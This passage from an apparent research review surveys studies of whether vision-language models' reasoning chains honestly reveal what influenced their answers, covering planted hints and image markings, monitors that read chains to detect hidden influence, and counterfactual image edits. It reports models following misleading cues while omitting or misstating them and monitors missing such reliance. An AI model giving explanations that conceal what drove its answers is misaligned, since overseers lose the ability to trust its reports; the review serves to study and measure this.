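Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the test to images. They used 100 questions from the CV-Bench benchmark, each asking which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera, and tried three cues in the text and three similar ones in the image.

| | Text cue | Image cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint drawn on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
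| Position | The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

Every question came in two versions, one with the cue pointing to the correct answer and one with it pointing to the wrong answer. If a cue affects the model, accuracy will be higher on the first version. To check that the gap wasn't due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the number of questions the model got right only when the cue pointed to the truth, and $b$ is the number it got right only when the cue pointed away from it. If $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 8, the gap is 12 percentage points and $\chi^2$ is 5.1, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. The researchers examined chains only for cues with a significant gap, and calculated acknowledgment only on the questions counted in $a$.

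GPT-4.1 then sorted the chains into three groups. In a "relied" chain, the model gives the cue as at least part of the reason for its answer. In a "discarded" chain, it mentions the cue but treats it as irrelevant, although its answer followed the cue. In an "unmentioned" chain, the cue doesn't appear. Only "relied" chains count as faithful.

Instruction-tuned and chain-supervised models almost never acknowledged a cue, however large its effect. The reasoning-trained models (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and o4-mini) acknowledged cues much more often, especially when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. But they acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and markings less often than hints. They hardly ever acknowledged the thickness of a box or the position of an object.

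The way the rate is calculated could explain part of this pattern. If chance switches are equally common in both directions, about 8 of the 20 switches in the example had nothing to do with the cue, so even a model that always acknowledged the cue's influence would mention it in only 12 of them. This effect is largest for weak cues. It can't explain a rate near zero, though, because a significant gap means the cue caused some of the switches.

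Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable, since a hint can pass for evidence in a way that a thick box can't. Alternatively, the box may affect the answer without the model representing it as a reason, in which case the model would have nothing to report. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers say they have no theory of the difference.

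They also couldn't see all of the reasoning. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's chain, and they had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into its answer. In *Lie to Me*, the text model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its visible answers, which indicates how much can be missed when the full reasoning is hidden. These figures come from keyword matching, so they count mentions rather than admissions of influence.

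### Chains that change direction

Sometimes the reasoning supports the right answer, but the model gives the wrong one. In one case, a model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was "indeed closer to the camera" and didn't mention the cue. In another, the model called the hinted answer spatially impossible but chose it anyway, saying it had been told to follow the hint.

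Balasubramanian and colleagues call such chains inconsistent. Inconsistent chains were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a reader could treat them as a sign of interference even when no chain names the cause. In models without reasoning training, most inconsistent chains contained no acknowledgment of the cue. Image cues produced fewer inconsistent chains than text cues, so this sign is less useful for image cues, which models are also less likely to acknowledge.

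The category is also broad. Under GPT-4.1's instructions, it covers any sudden reversal in the model's conclusion and any mismatch between the answer and its option letter, so some of these chains may contain a sensible correction or a slip. A mismatch between the chain and the answer also doesn't show which one is right. When Zhao and colleagues gave models wrong openings, as described earlier, some models kept the right answer while the chain supported the wrong one.

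### Birds and hair colour

Models can also pick up cues from their training data. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested two well-known cases. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify a bird as a water bird or a land bird, and the background may show the wrong habitat. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to decide whether a person is blond. Blond hair is more common among the women, so a model that relies on gender will do worse on blond men and on women who aren't blond. These are the results for five of the 12 models:

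| Model | CelebA: accuracy, gender misleads / helps | CelebA: acknowledged gender | Waterbirds: accuracy, background misleads / helps | Waterbirds: acknowledged background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82% / 92% | 0% | 75% / 98% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 88% / 94% | 0% | 49% / 97% | 41% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 87% / 94% | 0% | 36% / 95% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 86% / 93% | 0% | 85% / 96% | 87% |
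| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% / 92% | 0% | 90% / 97% | 70% |

Even instruction-tuned models, which almost never acknowledged a planted hint, readily cited the background, so acknowledgment does not require reasoning training. Many chains mentioned the person's gender, but almost none gave it as a reason for their answer about hair colour. Gender is a strange reason to give when the hair is in plain view, whereas a lake in the background is a sensible clue to the kind of bird.

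However, gender also mattered much less than habitat did. The largest gap on CelebA was 10 points, while LLaVA-CoT lost 59 points on Waterbirds. If gender changes only 5 to 10% of answers, a faithful chain of thought would rarely mention it. We also can't identify which answers depended on gender, because the photographs don't come in pairs that differ only in gender. Some of the gap may exist because blond men's hair colour is harder to judge in these photographs.

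### What a monitor can recover

GPT-4.1 was given the cue to look for when it sorted the chains, but someone overseeing a model in use usually doesn't know the cue. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues compared the two situations. They used the vision-only version of MathVerse, where the whole problem is in the picture, and added a text hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They cited a Stanford professor in one hint, and in another they told the model that it had bribed a staff member to reveal the solution. They kept only problems that the model solved in more than half of ten attempts without a hint.

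Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, then read the chains as one of two monitors. The hint monitor was given the hint and judged whether it had influenced the answer. The modality monitor was not told about any hint and judged whether the model had based its answer on the image. Because the hint was the only text that could suggest an answer, an answer taken from the hint should count as not based on the image.

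The score for both tasks comes from work on text models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its basic form:

$$G^2 = \mathrm{TPR}\times\mathrm{TNR}$$

TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging answers by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, so a monitor can't score well just by flagging more answers.

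The full score also allows for models that would have chosen the hinted option anyway. With $X=1$ when the hint is present and $Y=1$ when the model picks the hinted option, the total effect of the hint is

$$\mathrm{TE} = \Pr(Y=1\mid X=1) - \Pr(Y=1\mid X=0)$$

Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 10 of 100 without it. The total effect is 0.5, so the hint accounts for at least 50 of the 60 hinted answers. The score adjusts the true positive rate for this and also counts false alarms in runs without the hint (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*).

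The modality monitor did better on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models, where the hint monitor scored lower because the chains seldom mentioned the hint. The hint monitor did better on the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models. A second monitor model, InternVL3-38B, detected hints about as well as the first but was worse at judging modality for every model.

Two examples show how this happens. In the first, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the bribery hint, which pointed to 90°. It calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and answered 90°. The hint monitor found no mention of the hint and cleared the answer. The modality monitor flagged the answer because it didn't follow from the calculation.

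In the second, Qwen3-VL-32B worked out from the diagram that a tangent had length 2√3, but the professor's answer was 6. The model checked its calculation, got 2√3 again, and then answered 6 because it interpreted the prompt as an instruction to follow the professor. The hint monitor caught this easily, but the modality monitor classified the answer as based on the image because nearly all of the chain was careful geometry.

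Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent chains hide reliance on text. In this example, though, the chain was faithful in the relevant sense, because it openly stated why the model changed its answer. The monitor missed this statement, even though its instructions specifically covered a student who abandons what the image shows. The monitor's size may not be the problem, since GPT-5.4-mini got similar scores in a smaller check.

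The modality monitor's success with instruction-tuned models may also have a simpler explanation. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models could usually solve the problems without the hint. A monitor would therefore do fairly well by flagging chains whose reasoning didn't support the answer, without detecting any reliance on text.

For most hints, drawing the hint in the picture changed its effect and the monitors' scores very little. This seems to conflict with Balasubramanian and colleagues' finding that models acknowledge image cues less often. The kind of cue probably explains much of the discrepancy, because a written sentence is easier to cite than a thick box, even when the sentence is in the image. But models in the earlier study acknowledged even written hints less often when they were in the image, so the kind of cue can't be the whole explanation.

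A short chain can still acknowledge an influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained text models to reason in fewer tokens and found that they mostly kept acknowledging influences at a similar rate, though monitoring could become less reliable when the chains were cut very heavily. In one case, the chain became about 70% shorter with no loss in the monitoring score. For VLMs, shorter chains might help the modality monitor because it would have less geometry to filter out.

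### Chest X-rays

Whether an explanation admits what changed the answer matters more when the reader is a doctor. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) altered the text or the image in chest X-ray questions and evaluated six VLMs' explanations. On causal attribution, which concerns what influenced the answer, proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%, though some open-source models answered as accurately as proprietary ones. Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did.

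Four radiologists also rated explanations to check the automatic evaluator. Its agreement with them, measured by a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for clinical accuracy and 0.091 for whether the explanation's tone was suitably confident. All three figures fell within the range of the radiologists' agreement with each other, so the low figure for tone partly reflects how differently they judged it. The attribution scores are the most trustworthy of the three. Even the better group's 25.0% is too low to justify relying on an explanation to reveal a misleading cue.

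Moll and colleagues also report that a model can acknowledge a cue without grounding its answer in the X-ray.

### More acknowledgment, more errors

Rahimiakbar and colleagues recorded whether each response followed a misleading cue and whether its explanation mentioned the cue. For one image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple. When either a text hint or marks on the image suggested "red", the model reported a red polygon and did not mention the cue.

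The main comparison used 50 polygon images that the model had answered correctly without cues. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. Adding a text hint for the same wrong answer raised the errors to 49, but only six explanations mentioned neither cue. Counting only unacknowledged errors would make the second condition look much safer, although the model was wrong more often.

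The explanations were still incomplete. Of the 49 explanations that accompanied errors, 35 mentioned only the text hint, three mentioned only the marks, five mentioned both, and six mentioned neither. Recording only whether an explanation acknowledged a cue would obscure that 41 of the 49 left out the marks.

The researchers repeated the comparison on three other models and on photographs with recoloured objects. Each row uses the same images in both conditions.

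| Task and model | Images | Errors, marks only | Unacknowledged | Errors, marks and text | Unacknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 | 19 | 57 | 49 or 50 |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
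| Photographs, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| Photographs, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 23 |

Errors increased in every row of the table, but unacknowledged errors decreased only on polygons, for three of the four models. Models can acknowledge visual cues. InternVL3.5 mentioned the marks in 27 of its 31 errors on polygons, but in none of its 12 errors on photographs.

Mentioning a cue doesn't show whether the model followed it. When both cues were present, Qwen3.5's polygon explanations mentioned a cue in all 48 cases, but the model followed the cues in 24 of them.

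Asking models to acknowledge cues didn't reliably make them more resistant to those cues either. A prompt that asked Qwen2.5-VL to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues eliminated its six unacknowledged errors on 40 polygon images, but total errors stayed at 39. On photographs, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%. In a separate test, when the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong, unacknowledged errors fell from 39 to 5 of 49, but total errors stayed at 43.

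A language model did the labelling, and it agreed with the humans' final labels on 112 of 113 sampled judgments. The main weakness is that adding text makes the endorsement stronger and also supplies a cue that is easier to mention. The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that more acknowledgment means less influence, but it doesn't show that acknowledging a cue makes a model follow it.

The researchers also ran small tests on commercial models, with both cues present, using only items that each model had answered correctly without the cues. BLINK here means questions about art style and visual similarity.

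| Model | Task | Wrong answers that followed the cues | Unacknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | BLINK | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Photographs | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | BLINK | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

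The procedures differed between runs, so the table doesn't support a ranking of the companies. It shows that recent commercial models still follow planted cues, sometimes without acknowledging them, and that the same model can behave very differently from task to task. GPT-6 Luna ignored the cues on photographs but followed them on BLINK and never acknowledged them.

### Whether a chain can be faithful without naming the cue

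All of these studies treat a missing acknowledgment as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that it may only be an omission. A model's computation involves many factors, and any readable account must leave some of them out. A chain could accurately report part of the real reasoning without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava make three arguments, all based on text models.

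First, other tests disagree with the acknowledgment test. At least 80% of the chains from their smaller models were unfaithful when judged by acknowledgment, yet replacing such a chain with an ellipsis often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint. Like truncation, this shows that the answer depended on the chain, but not that the chain reported what caused the answer. In Zaman and Srivastava's comparison of faithfulness metrics, none consistently beat chance.

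Second, a model that omits the hint in one chain may mention it in another. If $n$ sampled responses switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 at $k=16$. With hints in the form of metadata or black squares, it hardly rose in any of the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting, and the difference between hints as evidence that they aren't just picking out lucky samples.

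But the formula rises with $k$ whenever $c$ is above zero. If 2 of 20 chains mention the hint, the score is 0.10 for one chain and 0.76 for ten, although each chain is as likely to omit the hint as before. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the score would be about 0.89 at $k=16$, while a 0.1% chance would give less than 0.02. So different base rates could produce both the steep curve and the flat one. Only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real, and its false detections also accumulate as $k$ grows. The researchers got the same findings when they reran other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, but they don't report doing this for faithful@$k$.

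Their third argument uses the direct and indirect effects of the hint. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given input $x$ and chain $c$, and let the subscript $h$ on $x$ or $c$ mark the version with the hint. Then

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

The indirect effect was significant in many settings even when the chain didn't mention the hint, so part of the hint's influence passed through the chain. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such chains aren't purely after-the-fact rationalisations.

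The kitchen example shows why this isn't enough for a reader. Suppose the prompt suggests that the blue mug is red, and the chain reads, "There is a red mug beside the kettle." Giving the model this chain without the hint might raise the probability of "red" from 0.05 to 0.85, an indirect effect of 0.80. The hint would affect the answer through the chain, but the reader would believe the colour came from the photo. Some of the effect might also come from the chain stating the answer, which was enough to change answers in the prefix experiments described earlier.

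The omission argument is most plausible for the thick boxes. A model may have weighed real depth cues and reported them accurately, and the box may have changed the answer only because the decision was close. The argument doesn't work for the refrigerator, because the stated reasons supported the other answer, so the chain doesn't explain the model's answer unless the cue is added.

The purple polygon is harder to classify because the chain falsely describes it as "red", which is more than an omission. The chain may faithfully report a false perception if the hint changed how the model perceived the colour, but it is a fabrication if the model represented the polygon as purple and wrote "red" to fit the hint. We can't tell which happened from reading the chain.

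Lack of space probably doesn't explain most of the omissions. Acknowledging a hint takes only a sentence, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models kept acknowledging hints in much shorter chains. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but they increased the number of chains without lengthening them.

The 35 explanations that mentioned only the text hint fit their distinction best. Either cue could produce the wrong answer, so citing the text was accurate but incomplete. A user who read such an explanation and deleted the hint would still leave the marks in place, and with only the marks present, the model was wrong on 44 of the 50 images.

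## Whether stated reasons survive changes to the image

A planted-cue test checks whether an explanation mentions a cause that researchers added. Researchers can also test the reason an explanation gives by changing the image, which is called a counterfactual test. If the explanation for the answer "winter" cites snow in a photo, they can remove the snow and ask the question again. If the snow was the only evidence of winter, the answer should change. Either way, the new explanation should no longer cite snow.

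### Inserting a word into a sentence

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this test for text, using small language models trained to choose a label and explain it. In one task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither. Given a description of a man in a black suit, a model labelled "A tall person in a suit" as neither, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changed to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

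If inserting the words $W$ changes the label from $y$ to $y'$, the new explanation $e'$ fails the test when it contains none of those words:

$$y' \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad W \cap e' = \varnothing$$

The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a model to find insertions that change the label. These are the results for the worst of four ways of training the explaining model on each task:

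| Task | An insertion changed the label | Explanation left the insertion out, among changed labels | Failures among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Commonsense questions | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 62% | 84% | 52% |

The last column doesn't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. Each method tried only 16 insertions per example, and a longer search would probably have found more failures. An explanation that leaves out the inserted word may still report another factor that mattered, as Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge. Some insertions produced odd sentences, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", which could change the label for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. When the label stays the same, the test can't show whether the explanation is faithful, as *Enhancing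 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the stated reason is sufficient. One model correctly chose "Monkeys have long necks" over "Giraffes have long necks" as the sentence that defies common sense, and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When they replaced the giraffe sentence with that explanation, the model chose the explanation instead. On this task, 23 to 40% of explanations failed in this way.

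### From words to pictures

Removing snow from a photo is harder than adding "blue" to a sentence, which leaves the other words unchanged. Researchers have to fill in the grass or road beneath the snow and keep the light natural, so they need an image generator that can repaint part of the picture. Covering the snow with a grey box would only hide it, and a model could reasonably infer that the snow was still there.

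Parcalabescu and Frank extended the word-insertion test to VLMs. *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (Süss, 2026) instead uses an automated pipeline to remove whole objects from the image. Seven VLMs judged whether a sentence fits a picture. Their explanations were often faithful by this test, but unfaithful cases appeared in every evaluation.

Explanations scored better when the model wrote them after its answer than before it. A model that explains afterwards has the answer in its input and can fit the explanation to it, though only an explanation written first can influence the answer. Atanasova and colleagues saw a similar tendency in text, where their models were in most cases more faithful when they wrote the explanation with the label in their input. The test checks whether the explanation reflects the edit, so it may give higher scores to explanations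 that fit the answer than to reasoning that produced it.

### Editing the evidence that the model cites

Süss chose objects to remove, whereas Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, let each model's own explanation determine the edit. Their method (EDCT) has four steps:

1. The VLM answers a question about an image. A follow-up message asks for the reason, based on the most important visual feature.
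2. A language model extracts the visual concepts that the explanation cites, such as "snow" or "the red colour of the car", and writes an editing instruction for each.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction and is told to leave everything else alone.
4. The VLM gets the edited image and the original question, and a language model judges its new answer and explanation.

For each edited concept $i$, the prediction change score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer is consistent with the edit. The concept consistency score (NCC) is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit. The counterfactual consistency score multiplies the two and averages over the $k$ concepts:

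$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{PCS}_i\cdot\mathrm{NCC}_i$$

Suppose a model answers "winter" and cites snow and bare trees. When the snow is removed, it answers "autumn", cites only the trees, and scores 1. When leaves are added to the trees, it still answers "winter", still cites bare branches, and scores 0, so its CCS is 0.5.

Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 items from OK-VQA, a set of photos paired with questions that require outside knowledge. The last column includes 95% confidence intervals.

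| Model | PCS | NCC | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 ± 0.09 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |

Gemini's lead may depend on the judge. For these scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a related model, both extracted the concepts and judged the responses. When Qwen3-235B did both jobs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.56, the same as the two best open models under Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model, but a higher score isn't evidence that a judge is more accurate. They report results with Qwen3-235B only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the other models' scores might have fallen too.

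The edits were also less clean than the method requires. In one worked example in the editing prompt, a man is identified as "a firefighter" because he wears full gear and holds a hose. The example instruction turns him into a woman and replaces the hose with a cello. This changes two things at once and leaves the gear, so "firefighter" would still be a sensible answer. The judge also received the written instruction rather than the edited picture, so if the editor had failed to remove the hose, a model that correctly reported a hose would have lost points.

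### A stricter version

A follow-up, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), addresses both problems. Its test no longer requires every edit to change the answer. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still right, and the new explanation only has to stop citing headlights.

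The follow-up also checks the edits automatically. A detector and a segmentation model outline the target, and the pipeline accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside it did. The second limit is loose, since an edit can change more than a quarter of the pixels outside the target and still pass.

The new benchmark has 300 items: 160 from OK-VQA, 80 driving scenes and 60 questions about 3D position and orientation. The table shows the shares of consistent answers and explanations after the first edit, then the CCS for up to two edits.

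| Model | Consistent answers | Consistent explanations | CCS, all items | CCS, 3D questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62% | 46% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Pixtral-12B | 58% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 51% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 55% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V | 67% | 62% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Every model's answers were more consistent than its explanations, so models sometimes correct the answer but still cite evidence that is no longer in the image. Small differences in CCS mean little, because Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 0.036 over five runs, about the same as its lead over GLM-4.6V. The edits also differed between models because they were based on each model's own explanations, and some explanations may be easier to test than others.

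The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgments. Two annotators agreed on 88 of the 100 edits they could both score, and the automatic score matched them on 83 of those 88. They looked at 128 edits in total, but one left 28 unscored and the other 16, for reasons that included invalid edits.

The score measures something closer to grounding than to faithfulness. In one case, a model identified a racket by its strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, and the model gave the same answer and still cited strings. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model misunderstood the image or relied on its priors. If it mistakenly saw strings and answered on that basis, its explanation was faithful but ungrounded. They state that the method doesn't recover the model's internal reasoning, and that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency. *On Measuring Faithfulness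 of Natural Language Explanations* makes the same objection to such tests in general.

### What each outcome permits

Suppose a model answered "winter" because of the snow, and an editor has replaced the snow with grass. There are four possible outcomes.

| New answer | New explanation | What we can conclude | What we can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autumn" | No longer cites snow | The output responded to the edit, which supports the stated reason | The editor also changed the light or the trees, and the model responded to that |
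| "Autumn" | Still cites snow | The new explanation is false about the image and doesn't fit the new answer | The original explanation was faithful |
| "Winter" | Cites bare trees instead | The snow wasn't necessary for the answer | The snow was a real reason and the trees were another, or neither mattered |
| "Winter" | Still cites snow | The explanation is false about the edited image | The model misread the image, or the editor left some snow behind |

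The result is hardest to interpret when the model gives the same answer but a new reason. The trees may have been enough evidence all along, or the model may have answered "winter" from its language prior and then cited whatever wintry detail was left. The stricter EDCT passes both cases if the remaining detail supports the answer. Removing every sign of winter would help distinguish the two cases, but each further edit introduces its own errors.

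A changed answer needs a control, like the second box Xiong and colleagues blacked out on chest X-rays. Here the editor could repaint something of similar size that the explanation didn't mention, such as a parked car. Another check would be to put the snow back, which should return the answer to "winter".

### When to call an apple red

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, used line drawings to avoid generative editing. A program coloured a chosen share of each object, from 0 to 100%, and left the rest white. Some objects got their usual colour (a red ant) and others got an unusual one (a blue strawberry). Some drawings were plain shapes with no usual colour.

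The researchers asked five VLMs what share of an object's pixels must be red for the object to count as red. They also asked, "What color is the apple in the image?" If a model's stated threshold is 50%, it should answer "red" for an apple that is 60% red and "white" for one that is 40% red. There is no correct threshold, so the test measures only whether the model follows the rule it stated.

GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a usual colour. In one response it set a threshold of 50%, noted that the apple was "predominantly white", but answered "red". Qwen3.5-9B followed its rule as little as about 20% of the time when objects had their usual colour. Larger models did better, but all five followed their rules less often on familiar objects than on shapes. When the amount of visible colour was matched, the gap in rule-following between usual-coloured objects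 and shapes was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 25 for GPT-5 and 32 for Qwen3.5-9B.

When a drawing had no colour, every model except Claude Opus 4.6 named a colour in 15 to 25% of cases. None of the models did this for shapes.

The study gave a similar task to 173 people, half of whom stated their rule before seeing the drawings and half afterwards. None of them named a colour for an uncoloured object, and whether an object was familiar made no difference to how well they followed their rules. But those who stated a rule first set an average threshold of 60% and then started calling objects coloured at about 33%. For drawings that were about half coloured, people's answers matched their stated rules only about 30% of the time.

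Nemitz and colleagues still describe people as faithful, because people tend to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. Measured against the thresholds implied by their answers, people were consistent more than 80% of the time. That standard is lenient, since it derives the rule from the same behaviour it is used to assess. Earlier research cited in the study found overestimates of 10 to 20%, which would explain only part of the gap between 33% and 60%. A firmer difference is that people broke their rules equally often on apples and pentagons, while the models' rates differed between the two.

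The researchers asked the models to estimate the amount of colour, to check whether they also misjudged it. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the true figures, so poor estimates can't explain GPT-5-mini's violations. The other three tended to overestimate, so some of their violations may be the same kind of mistake that people made.

The researchers' explanation is that world knowledge overrides the rule. Once a model recognises an apple, the apple's usual colour competes with the visible evidence and the stated threshold. This fits the uncoloured drawings well but the blue strawberries less well, because knowing that strawberries are red gives a model no reason to call a mostly white one blue. Nemitz and colleagues suggest that recognising the object is enough to disturb the judgement. Models may instead treat the white parts of a familiar object as paper left uncoloured, and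 name the only colour present.

When the image was in view, the models' rules also changed with it, and all five stated higher thresholds for drawings with more colour. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold for familiar objects rose from 30% for blank drawings to over 60% for fully coloured ones, while GPT-5's barely changed.
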